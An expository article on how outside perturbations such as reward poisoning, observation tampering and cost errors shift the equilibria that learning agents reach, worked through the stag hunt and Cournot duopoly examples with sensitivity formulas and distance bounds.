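# How outside disturbances shift the equilibria that interacting learning agents reach

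## Games, learners and kinds of disturbance

When several agents learn by playing the same game repeatedly, their behaviour often settles down, usually at an equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no agent can gain by changing alone. Pricing programs that share a market and trading algorithms can both behave this way. A perturbation is any change to the agents' rewards, actions or inputs from outside their learning rules. It may be hostile (someone tampers with a reward signal), well meant (a city subsidises one route through town) or accidental (a sensor drifts). The equilibrium shift is the difference between where the learners settle with and without the perturbation. Economists, game theorists and researchers in machine-learning security have all studied how large these shifts are and what it takes to cause them, mostly using different terms.

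### Games and their equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each, which turns everybody's joint choice into a number for that player. Write $x_i$ for player $i$'s action, $x_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. A best reply to $x_{-i}$ is an action that makes $u_i(x_i, x_{-i})$ as large as possible while the others stay put. A Nash equilibrium is a profile $x^*$ in which every action is a best reply to the rest:

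$$u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } x_i.$$

This inequality does not guarantee that the outcome is good for anyone or that only one such profile exists. The stag hunt, a game based on a remark by Rousseau, has more than one. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. A hunter alone is sure to catch a hare, but catching a stag takes both hunters. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gives each hunter's payoff as 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, 4 for hunting stag together and 0 for hunting stag alone. In the table, the row hunter's payoff comes first.

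| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other hunter goes for stag, the best reply is stag, which yields 4 rather than 3. If the other goes for hare, the best reply is hare, which yields 3 rather than 0. Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are therefore pure equilibria, meaning that each player picks a single action for certain. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each hunter picks stag with probability $p = 3/4$, because the expected payoff from stag, $4p$, then equals the 3 from hare. Since the game has three equilibria, "the" equilibrium of a stag hunt is ambiguous unless we specify which one the players are at.

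Some games have exactly one equilibrium. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies strongly monotone games, in which the players' payoff gradients jointly pull every strategy profile toward a single equilibrium with at least a fixed strength $\beta$. The Cournot game, where firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises, belongs to this class.

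### Learners, regret and two meanings of "converge"

A learner is an agent that adjusts its choices from round to round using the rewards it observes. A learner with full information sees after each round what every action would have earned, while one with bandit feedback (the name comes from slot machines) sees only the reward of the action it took.

Regret compares what a learner earned with what it could have earned by sticking to one action throughout:

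$$\text{Reg}^T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_t(a) - u_t(a_t)\big],$$

where $a_t$ is the action it took in round $t$ and $u_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in that round, given what the others did. For a no-regret learner, $\text{Reg}^T/T$ ends up at zero or below as $T$ grows. This is a weaker property than it may sound. Two hunters who always chase hare have zero regret, and so do two who always chase stag.

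In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, low regret implies closeness to equilibrium. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) restates Freund and Schapire's classic theorem that, after $T$ rounds, the players' average play is a Nash equilibrium up to an error equal to the sum of their regrets divided by $T$. If each player has a regret of 50 after 10,000 rounds, neither could gain more than 0.01 per round by switching away from their average strategy. In games with more players or without the zero-sum structure, the corresponding theorem requires low regret of a stricter kind and gives a correlated equilibrium, a looser kind of equilibrium in which the players' choices may depend on one another.

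Players' average play over time can converge to an equilibrium even if their current play does not (convergence of current play is called last-iterate convergence). For example, suppose two players each pick left or right, and the column player wins a point from the row player with probability 2/3 if the picks match and 1/3 if they differ. In equilibrium, each player picks left with probability one half. Now suppose instead that each player repeats a cycle of two rounds left and two rounds right, with one player a round behind the other. Over a full cycle, each picks left exactly half the time, as in equilibrium, but in every round each picks one side with certainty instead of randomizing.

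The gap matters in practice when studying disturbances, because an average dilutes recent behavior. If two players hunt stag for 9,900 rounds and a disturbance then makes them switch to hare for the last 100, the average is still 99% stag.

Current play is also harder to bring to equilibrium. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) studied zero-sum games with bandit feedback in which neither player sees the other's actions. They measured the total the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. Over $T$ rounds, this gap can shrink like $T^{-1/2}$ for average play, but they proved that no method can guarantee a rate better than $T^{-1/4}$ for current play. Leaving constants aside, guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes ten thousand rounds for average play and at least a hundred million for current play.

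In their proof, they raise or lower the row player's expected losses from picking left in a matching game by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and ask how the row player could discover which change was made. If the column player picks left with probability $1/2 + \delta$, the expected loss from left differs between the two versions of the game by only $4\delta\varepsilon$. At the column player's equilibrium, $\delta$ is zero and the two versions look identical. So the closer one player gets to equilibrium, the less the other can learn about the game. Fiegel and colleagues note that this obstacle disappears once players can observe each other's moves, and *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) establishes a rate of about $t^{-1/2}$ for current play in that setting.

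A guarantee for current play also has to hold at every round to mean much. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) describes a loophole in guarantees that cover only round $T$, which a learner can meet by running any no-regret method for $T-1$ rounds and then playing the average of those rounds once. For monotone games, Yao and colleagues state the speed of convergence as an exponent $\alpha$, where the typical distance between the choices in round $t$ and the equilibrium shrinks like $t^{-\alpha}$.

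### Kinds of disturbance

A single round offers several places to interfere. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, break it into four steps: the environment enters a state, the learner receives an observation, the environment receives the learner's action, and the learner receives a reward. A change to the state affects everything after it. A false observation leaves the world alone and changes what the learner chooses. Action poisoning replaces the chosen action before it takes effect, which alters the reward and the next state; a learner unaware of the swap credits the result to the action it meant to take. Reward poisoning changes only the number that the learner receives at the end of the round, so it can influence later behaviour only through learning. (McMahan and colleagues analyse a single victim whose policy, its rule for choosing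 actions, is fixed. The list of entry points carries over to games with several learners, but their results on optimal attacks need not.)

Agents can also exchange messages, which are inputs too. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on multi-agent systems, distinguishes intercepting and altering genuine messages from sending misleading ones. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) develops ways to choose which message to alter, which agent to target and when.

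When a disturbance affects rewards, it matters whether it changes the payoff itself or only the learner's observation of it. Suppose a faulty scale shows each hunter's share of the stag as 2 instead of 4. Hare, at 3, looks better whatever the other hunter does, so both learn to chase it. A tax of 2 on each share would produce the same readings and the same behaviour. But under the tax hare really is the better choice, while the hunters with the faulty scale each unknowingly get 1 less per round than they would by hunting stag together. Tsuchiya and colleagues distinguish the two cases for this reason, and show that regret computed from true payoffs differs from regret computed from observed payoffs by at most twice the total observation error.

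A disturbance may come from an outsider, another player or nature. An outsider, such as a regulator or a saboteur, need not have a payoff in the game. Another player acts from inside the game and lives with the results. An opponent that merely learns is part of the ordinary game. It becomes a source of disturbance when it departs from its learning rule, which Tsuchiya and colleagues measure as the summed distance between the strategy its algorithm prescribes and the one it plays. False observations can come from nature, through a flawed sensor, or from an attacker, and *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups both under observation uncertainty. An attacker can look for the error that does the most harm within a given size limit, whereas a faulty sensor's errors are not chosen to do harm. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe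 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly uses random errors, drawn uniformly from a fixed range, as the baseline for attacks that choose their errors deliberately.

Disturbances also differ in how long they last. A tax can be permanent, while a player might ignore its algorithm for the first thousand rounds and then follow it. Random noise may never stop, but if it averages to zero, it leaves every expected payoff, and so every equilibrium, unchanged. It can still slow learning, and in a game with several equilibria, an unlucky run of noise may move the players from one to another.

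Finally, sources of disturbance differ in what they know and how much they can alter. Standen and colleagues sort attackers by whether they know the target's inner workings (white-box), can only watch its behaviour or query it (black-box), or use no information at all. Small differences in access can matter. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an adversary that reads the agents' observations before altering them, like an eavesdropper, from one that alters them blind, like someone who spoofs a GPS signal. Yao and colleagues assume an attacker that sees each round's actions before deciding how to falsify the reward.

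An attacker's changes can be limited per round or in total. A cap of 0.1 per round still permits a total of $0.1T$ over $T$ rounds, which grows in proportion to $T$. An attack budget limits the total over all $T$ rounds, and it is sublinear if its average per round tends to zero as $T$ grows. For example, a budget of $T^{3/4}$ allows 1,000 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and a million units over 100 million rounds, or 0.01 per round. An attack that succeeds on a sublinear budget is more alarming than one that needs a fixed amount per round, because its effect persists even as the average change tends to zero.

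### Four different effects

Someone who reports that a disturbance "broke" a group of learners may mean any of four things.

**The equilibrium moves.** In the matching game, someone could falsify only the column player's rewards, and only in rounds when the row player picks left, so that a match appears to win with probability 7/12 instead of 2/3 and a mismatch with probability 5/12 instead of 1/3. The column player is then indifferent between its two actions only if the row player picks left two thirds of the time. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities must keep the other indifferent, so the row player's equilibrium probability of picking left moves from 1/2 to 2/3, although its own payoffs are unchanged. The column player's stays at 1/2. Yao and colleagues prove that in strongly monotone games, falsifying one learner's rewards on a sublinear budget is enough to make the whole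 group converge to a new point. If the falsification stops, the old equilibrium is again the only one, and agents that are still learning can return to it.

**The learners switch to another equilibrium that already existed.** Imagine a hundred hunters who pair up at random. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, puts the dividing line at 75% stag hunters, above which stag hunting takes over and below which hare hunting does. With 80 stag hunters, hunting stag pays about 3.2 on average and hunting hare pays 3. If a storm then forces ten of the stag hunters to hunt hare for a while, stag pays about 2.8 and others begin to switch. If six or more have switched by the time the storm ends and the ten return to stag, the group is still below the line and continues toward hare, even though the disturbance is over and the payoff table never changed. How much a deliberate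 source must pay also depends on whether its target is already an equilibrium. Yao and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses payments to steer no-regret learners to a chosen outcome. The total payment grows sublinearly in $T$ if that outcome is an existing equilibrium, but in proportion to $T$ if it is not an equilibrium.

**The equilibrium is unchanged, but learning may no longer reach it.** Tsuchiya and colleagues consider zero-sum games in which the payoffs are intact but the players deviate from their prescribed algorithms. If the two players' total deviations are $\hat C_x$ and $\hat C_y$, average play after $T$ rounds is within roughly $(\hat C_x + \hat C_y)/T$ of an equilibrium, up to logarithmic factors. A total deviation of 100 hardly matters over a million rounds, but with a deviation of a tenth in every round, the bound stops shrinking. The players might still reach an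 equilibrium in that case, but the proof no longer guarantees it. A player's own deviations add their full total to the bound on its regret, while its opponent's add only about the square root of their total.

**Some disturbances disrupt play without changing the learned policies.** Suppose two trained hunters follow a fixed rule of hunting stag if the partner's signal fire is burning and hare otherwise. Someone hides one fire. The hunter who cannot see it takes a hare and earns 3, while the partner waits alone for the stag and earns 0. Neither has learned anything, and when the fire is visible again they each earn 4 on the next hunt. Tampering with observations after training works this way, and so does the attack in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), where a single malicious participant learns to exploit teammates whose policies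 are frozen. The damage can be severe, but it is not an equilibrium shift, because no one except perhaps the attacker is adapting. This distinction applies to a good part of the security literature. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks during training from attacks on a finished system, and a survey of 57 papers by Standen and colleagues covers only attacks and defences at execution time. A drop in performance measured on frozen policies does not show where the same agents would settle if they went on learning under attack.

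## The Cournot game as a test model

A disturbance in the stag hunt mostly decides which of several equilibria the players reach. Measuring how far an equilibrium moves is easier in a game that has a single equilibrium and lets actions vary by small amounts. The Cournot game, which the French economist Augustin Cournot described in 1838, has both features. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games* (Shi and Zhang, 2020) points out that some electricity markets work roughly like this game, in that generators choose how much power to produce, and total supply and demand determine the price.

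### A market with two firms

Suppose two firms produce $x_1$ and $x_2$, so that total output is $Q = x_1 + x_2$. The price is $130 - Q$, and each unit costs 40 to make. Firm $i$'s profit is then

$$u_i = x_i(130 - Q) - 40x_i = x_i(90 - x_1 - x_2).$$

If the rival's output $x_j$ stays fixed, this profit is a parabola in $x_i$ with slope $90 - 2x_i - x_j$. The slope is zero at the top of the parabola, so the best reply is

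$$x_i = 45 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_j.$$

A firm's best reply is to make half a unit less for every extra unit its rival makes. Each firm is making its best reply to the other when both make 30 units. The price is then 70, the margin is 30 per unit, and each firm's profit is 900.

The firms could earn more by cooperating. Their joint profit, $Q(90 - Q)$, is largest when total output is 45. If they split that output equally, each produces 22.5 and earns 1,012.5. But the best reply to 22.5 is 33.75, so a firm that switches to it earns about 1,139, while the other firm's profit drops to about 759.

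At the other extreme, if each firm ignores its own influence on the price, it expands as long as the price exceeds its cost of 40. Total output then rises to 90, where no firm makes a profit.

| Outcome | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-profit maximum | 22.5 | 85 | 1,012.5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 30 | 70 | 900 |
| Competitive outcome | 45 | 40 | 0 |

These benchmarks let us classify the change when learners settle somewhere unexpected. Two firms have moved toward collusion if they end up producing 25 each, and toward competition if they end up producing 35 each.

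The same calculation works for $n$ firms. If the price is $a - bQ$ and every firm has unit cost $c$, each firm's equilibrium output is

$$x^* = \frac{a - c}{(n+1)\,b},$$

the price is $(a + nc)/(n+1)$, and each firm's profit is $b(x^*)^2$. With the numbers above, four firms make 18 each and sell at 58, while nine firms make 9 each and sell at 49. As $n$ grows, the price approaches the cost of 40.

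Puu (2006), in *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem*, also gives the formula for unequal costs. If firm $i$ has unit cost $c_i$ and the average is $\bar c$, its equilibrium output is

$$x_i^* = \frac{a - c_i + n(\bar c - c_i)}{(n+1)\,b}.$$

A firm stays in the market only if this number is positive, so its cost must be below the equilibrium price. A newcomer facing a monopolist with a cost of 40 can enter profitably even if its own cost is much higher, as long as it is below 85.

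### Strong monotonicity

Because profits are quadratic, their slopes are linear in everybody's output, and theorists can solve for equilibria and learning paths exactly. The slopes also give strong monotonicity an exact meaning. Write $v_i(x)$ for the slope of firm $i$'s profit with respect to its own output. A game is strongly monotone with strength $\beta > 0$ if, for any two profiles $x$ and $x'$,

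$$\sum_i (x_i' - x_i)\big(v_i(x') - v_i(x)\big) \le -\beta \lVert x' - x \rVert^2.$$

If we move from one profile to another, the change in the slopes opposes the move, by an amount at least proportional to the distance.

In the duopoly, $v_1 = 90 - 2x_1 - x_2$ and $v_2 = 90 - x_1 - 2x_2$. If the outputs change by $d = (d_1, d_2)$, the slopes change by $-Md$, where

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

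The left side of the definition then becomes

$$-(2d_1^2 + 2d_1d_2 + 2d_2^2) = -\big(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + (d_1 + d_2)^2\big).$$

Since $(d_1 + d_2)^2$ is never negative, the condition holds with $\beta = 1$. No larger value works, because $(d_1 + d_2)^2$ is zero when one firm raises its output by as much as the other cuts it. The pull is three times as strong as in that case when both firms change output by the same amount in the same direction. The eigenvalues of $M$ are 1 and 3. With $n$ firms and a price slope of $b$, the weakest pull is $b$ regardless of $n$.

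Other papers give different constants for the same game. *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games* (Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos, 2018) uses $\beta/2$ where the definition above has $\beta$, so the duopoly has $\beta = 2$ in that notation. Yao and colleagues use the definition above but give the strength of a Cournot game as $2b$, which would be 2 here. That appears to be a slip, because with this value a change of $(1, -1)$ gives $-2$ on the left side of the definition and $-4$ on the right, which violates the inequality.

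Strong monotonicity rules out a second equilibrium. At an equilibrium where both firms produce, both slopes are zero. If there were two such points, the left side of the definition would be zero and the right side negative, which is impossible. Bravo and colleagues credit the general theorem, which also covers firms at the limits of their capacity, to Rosen (1965).

It also says something about learning. Suppose each firm continuously adjusts its output in the direction of its own profit slope. The squared distance to equilibrium then changes at the rate

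$$2\sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)\,v_i(x) \le -2\beta\lVert x - x^*\rVert^2,$$

so the distance itself shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\beta t}$. Real learners adjust in separate steps, though, and may not know their slopes.

### When every firm plays its best reply

In the simplest learning rule, which Cournot's model suggests, each firm assumes that its rivals will repeat last period's output, and all firms switch to their best replies at once. If both firms in the duopoly start at 10, their outputs move to 40, then 25, 32.5 and 28.75. Each step overshoots the equilibrium but halves the distance to it.

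With more firms the same rule can fail. Let $e_i(t)$ be firm $i$'s distance above or below its equilibrium output in period $t$. Each firm cuts its output by half of any excess among the others:

$$e_i(t+1) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i} e_j(t).$$

Now add these equations over all $n$ firms. Each firm's error appears in the equations of the $n-1$ others, so the total error $E$ follows

$$E(t+1) = -\frac{n-1}{2}\,E(t).$$

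Differences between firms' outputs halve each period, so convergence depends on total output. With two firms, the total's deviation from equilibrium is multiplied by $-1/2$ each period, and play converges. With three, the factor is $-1$, and play cycles forever. If three firms start at 20 each, they alternate between 20 and 25, around their equilibrium of 22.5. With four, the factor is $-3/2$, and any deviation in the total grows.

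R. D. Theocharis published this result in 1960, and it usually carries his name, although Puu points out that the Swedish economist Tord Palander had derived it by 1939. Theocharis and Palander looked only at play near the equilibrium. Puu followed the growing swings until some firm's best reply would be a negative quantity, so the firm produces nothing. With more than three firms, all of which can cover their costs at the equilibrium, he found a cycle in which every firm shuts down every second period. In the running example, four firms that start at 17 each eventually produce nothing. Each then expects an empty market and makes the monopoly quantity of 45, for a total of 180. That is twice the quantity that would bring the price down to cost, so they all shut down again.

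Recognizing the cycle doesn't help the firms reach equilibrium. If they notice that it repeats every two periods and respond to what happened two periods ago, they produce a cycle of four periods. If they learn that pattern too, the cycle lengthens to eight. Puu shows that the only repeating pattern all the firms can correctly anticipate is the equilibrium itself.

*On the Stability of Cournot Equilibrium when the Number of Competitors Increases* (Puu, 2008) attributes the instability to the assumption of constant unit cost, under which every added firm could supply the whole market. If each firm instead has a capacity limit, and the limits shrink as firms are added, the instability disappears in the model. Stability also depends on the mix of learning rules. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) models best-reply firms competing with more sophisticated ones and recovers Theocharis's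 threshold of three as a special case. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors can make the equilibrium stable under a wider range of conditions.

### Smaller steps

The four-firm game is just as strongly monotone as the duopoly and still has a single equilibrium, but play fails to converge because best-reply steps are too large. In a more general rule, each firm changes its output by $\gamma$ times its profit slope. With a price slope of 1, as in the running example, the profit slope is twice the gap between a firm's best reply and its current output. A step of $\gamma = 1/2$ takes the firm all the way to its best reply, and a smaller $\gamma$ takes it part of the way. Each period, differences between firms are multiplied by $1 - \gamma$ and the total error by $1 - \gamma(n+1)$.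 Play converges if $\gamma$ is below $2/(n+1)$, which holds for best reply only when $n$ is less than three.

With $\gamma = 0.1$, four firms that start at 17 move to 17.5, then 17.75, and on toward 18.

Shi and Zhang prove a related result for policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Each firm draws its quantity at random around a mean, for example from a bell curve, and adjusts the mean in the direction that raises its expected profit. They call this a stochastic Cournot game because the quantities are random, not because the state of the market changes. The means converge exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium if the price is linear or if there are only two firms. In the duopoly, the randomness barely moves the equilibrium as long as draws below zero are rare, because it lowers each firm's expected profit by the variance of its own output, which is the same at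 every mean. The theorem assumes that firms follow the exact slope of expected profit, but a firm that sees only its realised profits would have to estimate that slope.

### Learning from profits alone

Bravo and colleagues study firms in that position. A firm cannot estimate the slope of its profit by trying two quantities and comparing the results, because its rivals may have changed their output in between. Each firm therefore uses one observation per round. It keeps a reference quantity $x_i$ and produces either $x_i + \delta$ or $x_i - \delta$ with equal probability. To estimate the slope, it divides the resulting profit by $\delta$ and reverses the sign if it produced the lower quantity.

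These estimates are right on average but extremely noisy. Suppose a firm in the duopoly has a reference quantity of 20, its rival makes 30 and $\delta$ is 1. If the firm makes 21, it earns 819 and estimates a slope of $+819$. If it makes 19, it earns 779 and estimates $-779$. The average of the two is 20, which is the true slope. A smaller $\delta$ keeps actual output closer to the reference quantity but increases the noise. At $\delta = 0.1$, the estimates are about $+8{,}020$ and $-7{,}980$.

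The method therefore shrinks both $\delta$ and the steps over time, with the steps shrinking faster so that the noise averages out. Bravo and colleagues prove that the firms' actual quantities then converge to the equilibrium with probability 1 in any monotone game. In strongly monotone games, the expected squared distance after $t$ rounds is of order $t^{-1/3}$, so the distance itself has a convergence rate of $\alpha = 1/6$. If the firms could observe their slopes, even with some noise, the rate would be $1/2$. Yao and colleagues report that a later method by Ba and colleagues reaches $1/4$, the best possible rate when firms observe only their profits.

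| Information and method | Convergence rate $\alpha$ | Increase in rounds needed to cut the distance to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy profit slopes | 1/2 | 100-fold |
| Profits only, Ba and colleagues | 1/4 | 10,000-fold |
| Profits only, Bravo and colleagues | 1/6 | 1,000,000-fold |

These are guarantees, so actual learners may do better.

Low regret alone does not guarantee that the firms reach the equilibrium. Suppose one firm makes 20 and 40 in alternate rounds while the other makes 40 and 20. The price is always 70, and each firm earns 600 and 1,200 in turn, or 900 on average. No fixed quantity earns more than that against a rival that averages 30, so both firms have zero regret after every second round. Yet they are never at the equilibrium, since a firm whose rival makes 40 would do better with 25 than with 20. Comparing each firm with one that always makes 30 shows that the two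 regrets add up to at least the sum of $(Q_t - 60)^2$ over all rounds, where $Q_t$ is total output in round $t$. Low regret therefore keeps total output near 60 and the price near 70 in most rounds, but it does not determine how the firms divide that output.

*No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games* (Shi and Zhang, 2019) reports that the actual play of no-regret learners converges to the Cournot equilibrium, without assuming monotonicity. Given the alternating example, this result must depend on how the particular algorithms adjust their output, as well as on their low regret.

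### Firms that don't know they have rivals

The firms in the previous examples need not know that they are playing a game, but their profits respond immediately to everyone's output. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) considers a harder case with sticky prices. Each period's price is a weighted average of the last price and the price that current output would imply, plus random noise, so today's output affects future profits. Each firm sees only past prices and its own quantities. It believes it is the only major seller and treats its rivals' effects as noise.

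A firm with such a mistaken model can still learn to respond correctly. It keeps its strategy, a linear rule linking output to price, fixed for a long stretch, adds small random variations, and fits a straight-line model of how the price moves. Its rivals also follow linear rules, so the fitted coefficients include their combined influence. When the firm optimises against its model, it therefore approximates a best reply to its rivals' previous strategies. Chu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the strategies converge to the equilibrium that fully informed firms would play. One condition is that each round of exact best replies would multiply the firms' distance from that equilibrium by at most a fixed factor below one. If that factor is small enough, the distance under learning shrinks roughly like $t^{-1/4}$.

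In the simulated duopolies, the measured exponents were between 0.25 and 0.27. But the runs lasted about 720 million periods, during which both firms earned less than their equilibrium profits. In a test with very sticky prices, publishing the market's total output made learning about six times faster.

Theocharis's problem returns when the stability condition fails. Chu and colleagues simulated a four-firm market that appears to have a single equilibrium, but in which small errors grow by about 12% with each round of best replies. None of the 200 runs converged, and in every one the firms ended up alternating between two sets of strategies, each the best reply to the other. Learners may therefore fail to reach an equilibrium even when it is unique, so a researcher has to check that the same learners converge without a disturbance before blaming it for a failure to converge.

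### What the model leaves out

In the basic Cournot game, profits depend only on what firms produce in the current round. Firms do not carry unsold stock into the next round or build up a base of loyal customers. Adding sticky prices relaxes this assumption but makes the equilibrium much more complicated.

The demand curve is also a straight line that the analyst knows, which makes the matrix $M$ constant and allows exact calculations by hand. If the curve bends, the pull toward equilibrium varies with the firms' quantities, and linear calculations become approximations, though they may still be good when the bend is slight. Chu and colleagues tested two mildly curved demand functions on firms that could learn only linear rules. The firms settled close to the true equilibrium, with mean squared errors of about 0.14 and 0.05 for quantities that typically ranged from 10 to 30.

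Finally, the players have no memory. A strategy in the basic game is a single quantity, so a firm cannot commit to a rule such as producing 22.5 as long as its rival does the same. Without the threat of retaliation, the joint-profit maximum is not an equilibrium. Learners that can base their output on past behaviour are playing a different game, and they sometimes learn to collude.

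## How far and in which direction an equilibrium moves

Suppose firm 1 in the duopoly comes to believe that each unit costs 49 to make, when the true cost is still 40. Its bookkeeping may be wrong, or someone may be falsifying its profit figures. At any given output of its rival, firm 1 now wants to make 4.5 fewer units. Its equilibrium output falls by more than that, because when firm 1 cuts back, the price rises and firm 2 expands, which makes firm 1 cut back again. The two best replies meet at 24 units for firm 1, which is 6 fewer than before, and 33 for firm 2, which is 3 more.

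### The sensitivity formula

We can find such shifts without solving the game again. At an interior equilibrium, where every choice lies strictly inside its permitted range, all the payoff slopes are zero. Let $\theta$ be the size of the disturbance, here the error in firm 1's cost, and let $v(x, \theta)$ be the list of slopes. The equilibrium $x^*(\theta)$ satisfies $v(x^*(\theta), \theta) = 0$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives

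$$J\,\frac{dx^*}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial v}{\partial \theta} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dx^*}{d\theta} = -J^{-1}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial \theta}.$$

$J$ is the matrix of payoff-gradient derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which player $i$'s payoff gradient changes as player $j$'s choice rises. $\partial v/\partial\theta$ is the direct effect on each player's gradient, and multiplying by $-J^{-1}$ accounts for all the reactions that follow. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (2021) uses the formula to predict how players will respond when a designer adjusts their incentives.

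In the duopoly, $J$ is $-M$, with $M$ the matrix from the previous section. The cost error lowers firm 1's slope by 9 and leaves firm 2's alone, so the shift is

$$M^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} -9 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -9 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -6 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Because the slopes are linear, the formula is exact for a cost error of any size, as long as both firms keep producing. In a game with nonlinear slopes, it is reliable only for small disturbances. For a large disturbance, we have to follow the equilibrium in small steps and recompute $J$ along the way.

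Total output falls from 60 to 57, and the price rises from 70 to 73. At the true cost of 40, firm 1 now earns 792 and firm 2 earns 1,089, compared with 900 each before. Someone could therefore raise firm 2's profit without interfering with firm 2 directly.

The opposite error helps the firm that makes it. If firm 1 believes its cost is 31, it makes 36 units and firm 2 cuts its output to 27. The price drops to 67, but firm 1 earns 972 and firm 2 only 729. Firm 1 produces more than its true cost warrants, yet it gains because firm 2 produces less.

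Some large disturbances don't move the equilibrium. Subtracting 1,000 from firm 1's reported profit in every round, whatever the firm does, leaves the slope of its profit unchanged, so the equilibrium stays where it was. For this reason, *Learning in Time-Varying Games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) measures how much a game has changed by the change in its payoff gradients rather than in its payoffs.

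With $n$ firms, a price slope of $b$ and a cost error of $s$ at one firm, the earlier formula for firms with unequal costs gives the shift directly. The error raises the average cost by $s/n$, so each rival's output rises by $s/((n+1)b)$. The affected firm's output falls by

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{s}{b}.$$

In the running example, where $b = 1$, the affected firm's output falls by $n/(n+1)$ times the cost change, and each rival's output rises by $1/(n+1)$ times it. When there are many firms, an error can cut one firm's output almost to zero while barely changing the price. With nine firms, for example, an error of 9 cuts one firm's output from 9 to 0.9, while each of the others goes from 9 to 9.9 and the price rises only from 49 to 49.9.

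### A bound on the distance

The formula requires the whole matrix $J$, but we can still bound how far the equilibrium moves if we know only $\beta$, the strength of the game's monotonicity. The argument also covers players at the edge of their permitted range, whose slopes need not be zero. At an equilibrium $x^*$, no player can gain by moving alone, so $\sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)\,v_i(x^*) \le 0$ for every feasible profile $x$.

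Now let a disturbance add $g$ to the slopes, and let $\tilde x$ be the new equilibrium. We apply the condition for $x^*$ at the point $\tilde x$, apply the condition for $\tilde x$ at the point $x^*$, and add the two:

$$\sum_i (\tilde x_i - x_i^*)\big(v_i(x^*) - v_i(\tilde x) - g_i(\tilde x)\big) \le 0.$$

By strong monotonicity, the part without $g$ is at least $\beta\lVert \tilde x - x^*\rVert^2$. The part with $g$ is at most $\lVert \tilde x - x^*\rVert$ times $\lVert g(\tilde x)\rVert$. Dividing by the distance gives

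$$\lVert \tilde x - x^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert g(\tilde x) \rVert}{\beta}.$$

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same two-sided test to bound how far an equilibrium moves when a payoff matrix changes.

For the cost error of 9, the bound is $9/1 = 9$, while the actual shift is $\sqrt{6^2 + 3^2} \approx 6.7$. The shift is smaller than the bound because $\beta$ measures the pull in the weakest direction, and a disturbance to one firm pushes only partly in that direction. If firm 1 overestimates its cost by 9 and firm 2 underestimates its own by 9, the outputs become 21 and 39. The change in the slopes and the shift both have size 12.7, so the shift equals the bound. The price stays at 70, so a regulator who watched only the price would not detect the shift. If both firms overestimate their costs by 9, the slopes again change by 12.7, but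 each firm's output falls by only 3 and the shift is 4.2.

### Choices at a boundary

A firm that has shut down may not respond to a disturbance. Suppose firm 2's true cost is 100. Firm 1 produces the monopoly quantity of 45, the price is 85, and firm 2's profit slope at zero output is $-15$. A subsidy of up to 15 per unit leaves both outputs unchanged. Each additional unit of subsidy raises firm 2's output by 2/3 and lowers firm 1's by 1/3, so a subsidy of 24 leads to outputs of 42 for firm 1 and 6 for firm 2. Someone who extrapolated from a small subsidy would wrongly conclude that subsidies don't work in this market.

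In the original duopoly, a cost error of 45 is enough to make firm 1 stop producing, and an error of 450 has no further effect.

In these examples the rate of response jumps, but the equilibrium moves continuously, as the bound requires. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) makes the same distinction for games on networks. It is easy to bound how far the equilibrium moves in these games, but whether its rate of change is well defined depends on further conditions on the players' constraints, which may be hard to check in advance.

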